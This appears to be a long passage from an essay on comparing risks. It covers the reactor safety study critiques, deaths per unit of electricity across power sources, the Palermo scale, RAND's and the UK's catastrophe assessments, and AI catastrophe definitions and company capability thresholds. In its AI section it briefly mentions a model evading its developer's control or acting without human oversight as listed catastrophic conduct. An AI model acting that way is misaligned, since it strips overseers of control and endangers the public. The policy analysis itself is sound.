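*Common-cause failures*, in which one event disables several parts at once, caused much of the trouble. Suppose two pumps each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of the failures come from a manufacturing defect that affects both pumps, both fail about one time in 1,000.

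The reviewers' most damaging example concerns control rods, which operators insert to stop the nuclear reaction. The team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and started from a chance of 1 in 10,000 for one rod. For a lower bound, they assumed that the rods fail independently, which gives $10^{-12}$. For an upper bound, they assumed that when one rod fails, all three fail 1% of the time, which gives $10^{-6}$. They then multiplied the bounds and took the square root:

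$$\sqrt{10^{-12}\times10^{-6}}=10^{-9}$$

The ordinary average of the same two bounds is about $5\times10^{-7}$, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues found no reason to prefer the square root and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was also absurd, because neighbouring rods can clearly share a defect.

A poor method can still land fairly near the right answer. The reviewers preferred a later NRC staff calculation for the whole emergency shutdown system. In 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience, the staff counted one system that turned out not to work, during a test at a German plant. With monthly tests, such a fault would last about two weeks before anyone found it, so the chance that the system would fail when needed is about

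$$\frac{1}{659}\times\frac{2}{52}\approx\frac{6}{100{,}000}$$

This is four to five times the study's estimate, and the team had allowed for an error of about that size. But one fault in 659 reactor-years is also weak evidence.

The team had also examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the error factor, even though reactors differ in ways that affect the risk. For example, one of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of a core melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten, but many similar plants had no such device in 1975.

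Lewis and colleagues also thought the list of accidents might be incomplete. They were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the team had concluded. No analysis of this kind can cover every sequence of failures, and some reviewers worried that an important one was missing. Others noted that nobody had found a sequence since 1975 that would double or triple the total, and they expected any omissions to raise the risk by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel dissented from the group's optimism about the method. He doubted it could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the operating record alone could prove.

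Some errors made the reactors look more dangerous. The team had made little allowance for operators improvising, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The team had also "smoothed" its results by adding to each category of release 10% of the probability of its neighbours, which inflated the probabilities of the rarest categories. The reviewers called the smoothing plain wrong and suspected that it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimated risk.

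Even the estimate of early deaths, the only deaths on the graphs, was less certain than it looked. The team assumed that hospitals across the country would give the victims careful supportive treatment. The reviewers thought this likely, although nobody had shown it was possible or planned it well. With minimal treatment, about three times as many people would die early.

### Why the error factor matters to the comparison

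Understating uncertainty in both directions still distorts the comparison, because the expected number of deaths depends on the mean, and a wider range raises the mean even when the middle of the range stays the same.

The study usually reported medians, and Lewis and colleagues found that some readers had taken them for means. The team described most of its uncertainties with a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If 90% of this distribution lies within a factor $k$ of the median, then

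$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}}=e^{\frac12\left(\frac{\ln k}{1.645}\right)^2}$$

The mean is 1.6 times the median for $k=5$ and about 17 times the median for $k=50$. An analyst who accepts the team's median but thinks the true error factor is 50 should expect about ten times as many deaths as one who also accepts the team's factor of 5. The figure of 50 is only illustrative, since the reviewers gave none, but it shows that greater uncertainty about the estimate raises the expected number of deaths, even if we don't know whether the estimate is high or low.

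Lewis and colleagues were most blunt about the executive summary, which was by far the most widely read part of the study. They found that it described the rest of the study poorly, and that it did not adequately show the full consequences of accidents or sufficiently stress how uncertain the probabilities were. They credited the main study with the first systematic calculations of latent cancers, thyroid damage and land contamination, so the summary could have reported them.

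### The Commission, the critics and the industry

In January 1979, the NRC's commissioners accepted the review's findings. They withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said that they did not consider the study's estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents reliable. The ratio of 10,000 and the individual risk of 1 in 5 billion both depended on that estimate. The commissioners did not abandon the method, and Wellock calls their decision a partial rejection.

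The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that had long criticised nuclear regulation, had published its own review of the study in 1977. It objected to the study's treatment of quality control, among other things, which Lewis and colleagues considered separately. Quality control matters because failure rates taken from well-made parts are a poor guide to a plant with faulty ones. A manufacturing defect can also be a common cause of several failures, as at a West German reactor where one defect disabled the relays of the shutdown system. The complaint is plausible, but it doesn't by itself show how much higher the risk estimate should be.

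Science Applications, Inc. gave the industry's reply in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities fund. The report compares the Lewis review with two earlier EPRI reviews and finds that they generally agree, except on failed emergency shutdowns and on whether the study's figures were too high or too low. Lewis and colleagues could not tell which, but Science Applications, Inc. concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at most about 4 times too low.

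This defence is weaker than it appears. Science Applications, Inc. also found the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13. The original range, a factor of 5 either way, spans a factor of 25. If the 13 applies to that span, the corrected range spans a factor of 325. It would be odd to be sure of the direction of an error with a range that wide, though it is possible if most of the range lies below the original estimate. The institute was also defending its own earlier reviews, so its agreement with them is weak evidence.

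In March 1979, ten weeks after the commissioners' statement, the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. Wellock credits the study with identifying the weaknesses that led to the accident, in which human error made a small loss of coolant worse. The accident vindicated the study's ranking of accident types but is much weaker evidence about its probabilities. If American plants had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, the study's frequency implied a 2.5% chance of a melt, and a frequency five times higher implied about 12%. One accident favours the higher frequency, but not decisively. The accident is an even weaker test of the study's graphs, because it caused no early deaths from radiation.

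The comparison with other technologies was still in use in December 1979, during a pause in reactor licensing, but the claim was much weaker than the earlier factor of 10,000. In correspondence from the NRC, the safety advisers said only that reactor risk was comparable to or less than that of many other technologies.

### The comparison of 1981

Coppola and Hall (1981) revisited the comparison for the NRC in *A Risk Comparison*. They worked at Brookhaven, the laboratory that produced the 1957 estimate, and took their data on natural and man-made hazards from the existing literature. They compared only deaths, leaving out property damage. In the 1975 comparison, reactors' safety advantage over other hazards had been ten times smaller for property damage than for deaths.

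A comparison of deaths must still specify which deaths to count. According to the 1975 footnote, other hazards have long-term effects too, so someone could defend the graphs by arguing that late deaths from other disasters would outnumber those from reactors if anyone counted them. If, for illustration, air crashes, hurricanes and tornadoes caused 80 uncounted late deaths a year, that would be about 38 times the 2.1 latent deaths a year that the 1975 study implies for 100 reactors, and the defence would succeed on totals. Fires and toxic releases could add more, because smoke and gas can cause cancers that nobody can trace to these events.

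But the error in the graphs depended on the proportion of deaths left out, not the total. The 80 late deaths would add only 4% to the 1,962 deaths a year that the 1975 table gives for air travel, hurricanes and tornadoes together, too little to see on a logarithmic graph. The reactors' 2.1 late deaths are about 700 times their early deaths. The footnote's rule would have treated both sides alike only if those three hazards had also caused about 700 times as many late deaths as early ones, or some 1.4 million a year. About 1.9 million Americans died each year of all causes.

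## Baselines and reports that rank many hazards

Even if the 1975 comparison had counted late deaths on both sides, it would still have compared reactors with hurricanes and meteorites, which are not alternatives to them. A graph of unrelated hazards can show whether a risk is unusual, but deciding whether to build reactors requires comparing them with the alternatives.

Risk reports commonly use four baselines. The table applies them to the example plant and to the source that would replace it, which kills two people a year. It also uses an invented figure for flood risk in the region, where a flood kills at least 100 people once in 200 years.

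| Baseline | Question it answers | Result for the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk | Is the addition noticeable? | It adds 2% to a neighbour's yearly risk of a fatal accident |
| Another way to get the same benefit | Which option is safer? | It kills half as many people as the alternative |
| Natural rate of similar events | Is this hazard unusual? | Its accident is a fifth as frequent as a comparable flood |
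| The world without the activity | What did the activity add? | One death a year, if nothing replaces the plant |

The American 0.1% rule for reactors uses background risk as its baseline. This suits a regulator deciding whether a reactor's neighbours should worry, but almost any risk looks small against a large enough background. Coppola and Hall put the expected toll of American disasters with more than ten deaths at under 1,000 deaths a year, across all the natural and man-made hazards they covered. That is less than 0.1% of all American deaths but about 1% of accidental ones, so the same disasters look at least ten times more important when compared only with accidental deaths.

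Comparing the world with and without an activity requires knowing what the activity caused, which is hard to establish. Coppola and Hall cite a ranking by Cohen and Lee of conditions that shorten life, in which being an unmarried man shortens it by 3,500 days and radiation from the nuclear industry by 0.02 days. The figure for unmarried men presumably comes from comparing them with other men. But illness can keep a man from marrying, so marrying would not add all 3,500 days to his life. The radiation figure is an estimate of the harm that would disappear if the industry did, so the two figures are not directly comparable, even though both are in days.

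### Nuclear and oil in 1981

A ranking can also reverse when the analyst keeps the same baseline but changes which harms to include. Coppola and Hall give an example in a table comparing the risk to the public from nuclear and oil-fired power.

| Harm counted | Nuclear deaths | Oil deaths | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents only | 0.00006 | 0.00002 | Nuclear, by a factor of 3 |
| Continuous operation at regulatory limits | 1 | 60 | Oil, by a factor of 60 |

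These ratios hold in any unit, such as per plant or per year, as long as it is the same for both fuels. If the two rows also share a unit, the ranking depends almost entirely on routine operation. Nuclear accidents would have to be about a million times deadlier for the two fuels to rank equally.

The second row assumes that both kinds of plant release as much pollution or radioactivity as the rules allow, so it compares two sets of regulations as much as two kinds of power station. If a regulator cut the permitted pollution from oil plants by 90%, and estimated deaths fell in proportion, the ratio would drop from 60 to 6, even if every oil plant were already cleaner than the new limit and changed nothing. Someone choosing what to build needs estimates of what plants actually release.

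### Deaths per unit of electricity

A comparison of alternatives works only if each supplies the same benefit, so analysts comparing power sources divide deaths by electricity produced. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980) did this when a commissioner questioned its claim that reactors were at least about as safe as other power sources. The committee cited a 1978 estimate by Hamilton and Manne of the harm from producing 10 billion kilowatt-hours in 1975, which is about what a 1,000-megawatt plant would generate in 14 months at full power.

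| Source | Deaths | Disabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10–200 | 300–500 |
| Oil | 3–150 | 150–300 |
| Natural gas | 0.06–0.3 | 4–27 |
| Nuclear | 1–3 | 8–30 |

The estimate supports the committee's claim for coal and oil but contradicts it for gas, which it puts at 3 to 50 times safer than nuclear power. The committee left gas out of its comparison when it wrote that every study it had summarised found nuclear risk smaller than that of "other existing (coal and oil)" methods.

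Hydroelectric power is missing too. The committee had essentially no risk estimates for large hydroelectric accidents, although it thought the expected deaths "should not be insignificant". It also acknowledged that the published comparisons did not explicitly include war over oil, the spread of nuclear weapons, or warming from carbon dioxide, whose effects it called uncertain but "potentially catastrophic". Three of its fellows surveyed the studies for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and listed the choice of "an unbiased common denominator" among the difficulties. Kilowatt-hours are a fair denominator for the deaths in the table, but dividing by them does not account for harms that nobody has estimated.

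The committee calculated that the toll from reactor accidents would have to be about 500 times higher for nuclear power to be as dangerous as coal. It seems to have counted latent deaths in full, without first dividing them by 30. The Reactor Safety Study, on which all the accident estimates rested, put latent deaths at 2.1 a year from 100 reactors. That is about 0.024 deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, assuming 1,000-megawatt plants at full power. Multiplying by 500 gives 12 deaths, just inside coal's range. If the committee had divided latent deaths by 30, it would have needed a factor of about 15,000. Counting them in full is the right choice here because most deaths from burning coal are also delayed.

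To be cautious, the committee also assumed that core melts were 20 times more likely and their consequences 5 times worse. These assumptions raise the accident toll to about 2.4 deaths and the nuclear total to between 3 and 5, which is still comparable to or below the range for oil.

Two members dissented: Harold Lewis, who had led the 1978 review of the study, and P. G. Shewmon. They objected that the factors of 20 and 5 had "no solid basis", and that the committee had estimated the risk to someone living right beside a reactor without doing the same for other power sources. The second objection is correct, because a fair comparison would include the person living beside the coal plant. The first is less convincing, because multiplying the risk of the option that appears safer by a pessimistic factor is a reasonable way to test whether the conclusion holds, provided nobody later quotes the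 inflated figure as an estimate.

*Reactor Accident Risks in Perspective* puts American reactor accidents at about 4 premature deaths a year and air pollution from coal at thousands of times that number. Nobody can individually detect deaths from pollution or cancers from a reactor accident, yet some people give pollution deaths less weight for this reason. Counting only detectable deaths would cut the reactor toll to a few per century. An analyst can count all estimated deaths or only detectable ones, but has to apply the same rule to both fuels.

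Recent figures give a different ranking from the 1978 one. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research site, gives about 25 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours for coal, 18 for oil, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. By these figures gas is roughly 100 times deadlier than nuclear, whereas the 1978 estimates made it several times safer. The rankings differ probably because Ritchie counts deaths from air pollution for gas as well as for coal and oil, while the 1978 estimate for gas is too small to include many such deaths.

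Ritchie includes deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima in the nuclear figure, but estimates of their latent deaths vary widely. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 billion kilowatt-hours in total. If Chernobyl alone eventually kills 27,000 people, as in Gronlund's worldwide estimate, nuclear power causes at least 0.27 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours. This is about nine times Ritchie's figure but a tenth of the figure for gas. The choice of estimate therefore hardly affects nuclear power's rank against fossil fuels, but it could change the order of nuclear, wind and solar power, whose death rates are all very low.

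The commissioner had also asked why a comparison with unrelated technologies mattered. The committee answered that it shows which risks society has "accepted, tolerated, or imposed", and helps show where money could reduce risk most effectively. It cited dams that were kept full even though engineers estimated their chance of failure at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year. But people living below such a dam may not know the odds, so their silence doesn't show that they accept the risk.

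The argument about money is better, but it requires a different figure, the cost per life saved. Coppola and Hall cite costs from $500 for compulsory seat belts to $7.68 million for straightening and levelling roads. Both measures address the same hazard, so a government cannot choose between them based on the size of the hazard.

### The Palermo scale

Nobody gets any benefit from an asteroid, so there is no alternative way to obtain it. Astronomers instead compare a possible impact with the natural rate of impacts, using the *Palermo scale*:

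$$PS=\log_{10}\frac{P}{f_B\,T},\qquad f_B=0.03\,E^{-0.8}$$

$P$ is the probability that the asteroid hits the Earth, and $T$ is the number of years until the possible impact. $E$ is the energy of the impact in megatons of TNT, and $f_B$ is the assumed yearly frequency of impacts with at least that energy. A score of 0 means the asteroid is as likely to hit as a random object of that size or larger is to hit before then. Each point changes the ratio by a factor of ten, so a score of −2 means the impact is a hundredth as likely as a background impact.

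Suppose astronomers find an asteroid 300 metres across with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the Earth in 20 years. At a typical density and speed, its energy would be about 1,800 megatons. The formula gives a background frequency of about 1 in 13,000 a year, or 0.0015 over 20 years:

$$PS=\log_{10}\frac{0.0001}{0.0015}\approx-1.2$$

The score depends on the assumed natural rate as much as on the asteroid. A 2024 assessment by the research institute RAND gives a longer interval between impacts of this size, about 100,000 years. At that rate, the background falls to 0.0002 over 20 years, and the score rises to −0.3. The same asteroid's risk would then be half the background instead of a fifteenth of it.

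Because $T$ is in the denominator, the score would fall to −2.2 if the possible impact were 200 years away instead of 20. This helps astronomers decide which objects to watch first, since a later impact would leave plenty of time for deflection. But the scale doesn't account for how many people would die, and it scores each asteroid separately. Fifteen asteroids like this one, each with a score of −1.2, would together be about as likely to hit as the entire background.

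A natural baseline works less well for hazards that people create. Suppose natural pandemics kill 10 million people once a century, an average of 100,000 a year. A laboratory that caused equally bad pandemics a hundred times less often would score −2 on a scale of this kind, but it would still kill an average of 1,000 people a year, which no licensing authority should regard as negligible. Deaths from natural pandemics are a good reason to spend money on pandemics, but they don't make it acceptable for a laboratory to cause more.

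### RAND's assessment of six hazards

In 2022 the U.S. Congress required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The resulting report, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence.

The severity scale comes from the act and contains no numbers. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. These definitions have the advantage of including a collapse that kills fewer people than a war. But two analysts could agree on a death toll of 50 million and still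 disagree on whether the event qualifies.

Congress asked about 30 years, but RAND gives likelihoods over several periods. The last column converts them to 30 years, assuming a constant yearly rate.

| Hazard | Likelihood in RAND's summary | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 metres across | Every 100 years or so | 26% |
| Asteroid about 300 metres across | Every 100,000 years or so | 0.03% |
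| Asteroid about 3,000 metres across | Every 10 million years or so | 0.0003% |
| Supereruption | 0.000067 a year | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to over 80% in the 21st century | Near zero to over 38% |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Under 1% | No conversion |
| Pandemic | No single figure | None |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | None |

Even after conversion, the rows don't make a proper ranking. A 30-metre asteroid can devastate a city, which is not a global catastrophe, while a 3,000-metre one would cause devastation worldwide. The entry for warming is a temperature, so the damage at that temperature needs a separate estimate.

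The probabilities also come from very different evidence. Geologists and astronomers can estimate the frequency of eruptions and impacts from craters, deposits and observations of the sky. The constant rate is reasonable to assume for a supervolcano but not for nuclear war because, as RAND points out, leaders' decisions can change the risk quickly. The range for nuclear war is so wide that it could rank far below or far above a supereruption in the table. Taking the midpoint would hide the disagreement and produce a figure that perhaps few of the forecasters would support.

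RAND gives separate estimates for direct deaths from nuclear war, in the hundreds of millions, and indirect deaths, in the billions. The indirect deaths, for example from famine, would generally come later. RAND does not add the two figures together, discount the later deaths or convert them to life-years. Keeping the figures separate is sensible because the evidence for direct effects is better. But a reader who counted only the well-understood deaths would leave out most of the toll, as would a reader of the 1975 reactor graphs who left out latent deaths.

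For AI, RAND found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling on the likelihood or consequences, so it gives no probability. It describes AI mainly as amplifying other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but also lists damage to government and infrastructure and the possibility that humans lose control of their future.

If AI helps someone cause a pandemic, the deaths belong in both the AI row and the pandemic row, so adding the rows would count them twice. Separating AI's share requires estimating its marginal risk, which isn't necessary for asteroids.

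RAND plots the six hazards by the geographic extent of their consequences and the quality of the evidence, but not by likelihood. Planners can use the diagram to see where they know enough to act. RAND recommends detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and research where it is not, which could leave the least-studied hazard with the fewest preparations, however dangerous it is. RAND partly guards against this by also recommending strategies that adapt to uncertainty nobody can remove. Its options for AI include human oversight of high-risk decisions and a pause in development until safety protocols exist.

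RAND marks response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. That entry seems too pessimistic. If AI amplifies pandemics, then the faster development of medical countermeasures that RAND recommends for pandemics would help against AI risk too, as would stockpiling masks, and planners can do both without knowing whether AI helped to design a virus.

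### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, ranks far more hazards and places nearly all of them on one grid. It has 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, from heatwaves to attacks on satellites. The register is the public version of the government's internal security assessment and omits some highly sensitive risks, so its ranking is incomplete.

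The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that impact is scored from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on the most severe consequences across seven kinds of harm, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment. A failure of the water supply moved up to 5 in this edition because officials now expect much worse effects on essential services. An accident like Fukushima could therefore score highly on this scale.

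Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* puts a "moderate" impact, the middle class, at up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. The top class has no upper limit. It includes both a national power cut and a pandemic that makes half the population ill, although the pandemic could kill far more people. If one in 1,000 of those who fell ill died, there would be about 34,000 deaths.

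Likelihood also has five classes: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Officials estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, but of malicious acts such as cyberattacks over only the next two, because those threats change faster. That is a fair reason, but using different periods means that two risks in the same column may not be equally likely. A 5–25% chance over five years is about 1–6% a year, while the same chance over two years is about 3–13% a year. If a malicious risk of 15% over two years continued at that rate, it would reach 33% over five years and belong in the top class.

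The words for these classes can also mislead. The UK government rates the 5–25% likelihood of a new pandemic as "High", but Infosecurity Magazine reports the wording "highly unlikely" for a cyber risk in the same range. Both descriptions make some sense, because a 10% chance is high for a catastrophe, but the event will probably not happen.

The lowest class has no lower limit, so a supereruption, at about 0.03% in five years, falls in the same class as a 3,000-metre asteroid, which is hundreds of times less likely. The class also includes risks that a local regulator would reject. A chemical site with an accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years is right at HSE's limit, but the chance of that accident in five years is only 0.1%. A hundred such sites would have a combined chance of about 10%, three classes higher. The register covers national risks, so its grid should use the combined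 figure.

### One scenario for each risk

For each hazard, UK officials choose a *reasonable worst-case scenario* instead of plotting a whole frequency–fatality curve. This is the worst plausible version of the hazard, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the government's emergency planners explain that this avoids comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. They ask the department responsible for each risk to base the scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets and historical precedent. Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the assessments.

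The likelihood on the grid applies only to that scenario. The UK government's *Risk assessments*, from an earlier edition, defines it as the chance that the scenario occurs at least once in the period. The score for "pandemic" is therefore the chance of the specific scenario described, not of any pandemic.

The choice of scenario can move a hazard across the grid. The chemical works from the discussion of frequency–fatality curves has three possible accidents, and over five years they have these chances:

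| Accident | Deaths | Chance in five years | Likelihood class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 5 | 4.9% | 3 |
| Fire | 50 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Toxic cloud | 1,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

The cloud accounts for half of the works' expected deaths, yet an official could exclude it as a highly unlikely extreme and defend the fire as the reasonable worst case. A whole curve would show the cloud, but 95 curves would be hard to fit on one page and harder to explain to a local council. One demanding scenario is probably enough for emergency planning, where a hospital mainly needs to know how many patients to prepare for, but it isn't enough for deciding which hazard to prevent.

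The register leaves slow harms off the grid. The UK government separates *acute risks*, sudden events that need an emergency response, from *chronic risks*, which do their damage gradually over years. It classes climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI as chronic, and assesses them by another method in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Because this division depends on how quickly a hazard develops, not on when its victims die, it doesn't settle how to count cancers that appear 20 years after a sudden release of radioactive material.

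AI still affects the grid, because officials must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones. The guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. Officials therefore don't have to invent a probability for "AI", and they avoid the double counting that RAND's separate row could cause. But the classes are wide enough to hide AI's effect. If AI doubled the chance of a particular attack from 6% to 12% over two years, the attack would stay in the same class.

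## What AI reports and laws count as a catastrophe

An accident that killed 60 people would rate no higher than "moderate" in the UK register if judged by deaths alone. If an AI model had helped cause those deaths, they could count as a catastrophe under California and New York law.

California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most powerful AI models, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things, as summarized by the law firm Goodwin in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025): helps someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or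 nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same numbers and nearly the same wording. Under the act, a fall in a company's share value does not count as a loss of property. New York will enforce it from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

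Because the legal definition of catastrophic risk covers only listed kinds of conduct, a model could contribute to many deaths without meeting it. If a hospital's AI system miscalculated drug doses and killed 200 patients in one night, the deaths would probably not qualify, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped control. Expert help with a biological weapon counts even if a person directs every step, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts largely alone. So if a criminal closely supervised a model while it shut down a hospital network, and 60 patients died, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition.

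Legislators revised the definitions. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that an earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries but also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". New York's threshold was also 100 people before the amendment, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

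California's final law covers more single disasters than the draft did, but fewer series of small ones. If AI agents attacked 120 hospitals over three months and one patient died at each, the draft would probably have covered the attacks. The final law would cover them only if a court or regulator treated all 120 as one incident. Britain's criterion for industrial sites has a similar weakness, because its result depends on what counts as one activity.

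The single-incident rule also affects which financial losses count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites $16.6 billion in losses reported in 859,532 internet crime complaints to the FBI in 2024. The total is more than 16 times California's $1 billion threshold, but the average loss per complaint was about $19,000. AI could therefore greatly increase fraud without causing a single billion-dollar incident.

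### The EU and the companies

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic risk", which includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not specify a death toll or sum of money. The accompanying code of practice names four risks that companies must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

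AI companies write safety frameworks that describe the harms they want to prevent and how they manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve of these frameworks and credits OpenAI, xAI and Magic with putting numbers on severe harm. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

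| Definition | People | Money | Single incident | Time window | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes | None | Model materially contributes through listed conduct |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same, excluding lost share value | Yes | None | Same |
| EU, systemic risk | No number | No number | No | None | Risk specific to the most capable models |
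| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Not stated | Not stated | Harm must be "net new" |
| xAI, misuse | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |

Dividing the money in each row by the number of people shows how differently the definitions weigh financial damage against harm to people. California's threshold is $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured, xAI's is $10 million for each death, and OpenAI's is very roughly $100 million for each death. These ratios affect which disasters qualify, though nobody claims that they are the value of a life. A definition with a high ratio sets a high bar for purely financial disasters relative to its bar for harm to people.

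### Fifty-one deaths and a million deaths

California's definition has no upper limit, so it puts an attack that kills 51 people in the same category as a pandemic that kills a million. If a model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 60 people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million, both risks count as catastrophic.

| | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
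|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1% | 0.6 |
| Pandemic | 0.01% | 100 |

A safeguard that halved the chance of the attack would cut the chance of a catastrophe almost in half but expected deaths by only 0.3%. A safeguard that ruled out the pandemic would cut expected deaths by more than 99% but lower the chance of a catastrophe only from 1.01% to 1%. If the developer reported only the chance of a catastrophe, the first safeguard would look far better.

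The single category is less of a problem for the laws themselves. Legislators need a threshold above which developers must publish their safety policies, and it is reasonable to impose that duty for both dangers. The category causes problems when developers use the legal definition to report the amount of risk. Reporting a separate figure for each size of disaster, as on a frequency–fatality curve, would avoid these problems.

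The laws also don't specify a frequency. Britain's criterion for industrial sites starts at almost the same number of deaths but sets a limit of once in 5,000 years. In California and New York, the risk only has to be "material", and two developers could interpret that word very differently.

### Capability thresholds and ratings in words

Neither definition requires a developer to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, and a large developer could apparently comply with New York's act without stating one. The act requires the developer to set thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it may include in a *system card*, a document describing the model and its safety tests.

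Developers mostly report whether a model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues collected the cyber thresholds of three leading companies in July 2026.

| Company and level | Cyber threshold, in brief |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
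| OpenAI, Critical | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | None |

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would follow. Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, but they point out that a model could reach the High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold, for example if it could automate attacks that criminals already carry out cheaply. Neither of the other two companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

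Anthropic warned in its earlier policy that cyber capabilities could pose serious risks but had not decided on a threshold, and it dropped the category in the February 2026 version. It still tests for these capabilities, but it has no cyber threshold for a model to cross. So if Anthropic reports no crossing, that doesn't mean its model is less capable than one OpenAI rates High.

A threshold can be precise without measuring deaths. One OpenAI threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research is met when they produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. An outsider with the right records could check whether this had happened, but would not know how many people the faster progress had put in danger.

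Some companies also rate risks in words or scores. According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability. A likelihood rating such as "low" is informative only if the company gives the range of probabilities it covers, as the UK government does for its likelihood classes. If "low" could mean anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 a year, the expected deaths from an attack that would kill 10,000 people could be anywhere from 0.01 to 100 a year. Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated the maximum risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

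A reader can compare two models from the same company if the company applied the same threshold to both. The comparison is coarse, because if both models have crossed the threshold, the newer one could be slightly or vastly more dangerous. Comparing models from different companies requires the same test under similar conditions, but Anterola and colleagues observe that companies often use internal tests that outsiders can't verify. Comparing OpenAI's "High" with a "high" from Cohere would be meaningless, because OpenAI's term refers to a level of ability and Cohere's describes likelihood or severity.

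Developers have good reason to report capabilities, because they can test what a model does before anyone gets hurt but have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. An honest capability rating is better than an invented probability. But a capability is closer to a hazard than to a risk, so the rating can't be compared with a reactor's risk of 1 in 2 million a year.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

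Existing probabilities for AI catastrophes come from asking people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three.

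The survey covered 24 areas of AI risk, from toxic content to cyberattacks. Experts rated severity only in areas they said they knew, so each area had between 34 and 163 raters. For each area, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments "continue their existing practices" and add no safeguards specific to AI, and again for a scenario with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

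The scale covers ten kinds of harm. Three of them appear here, with the descriptions shortened.

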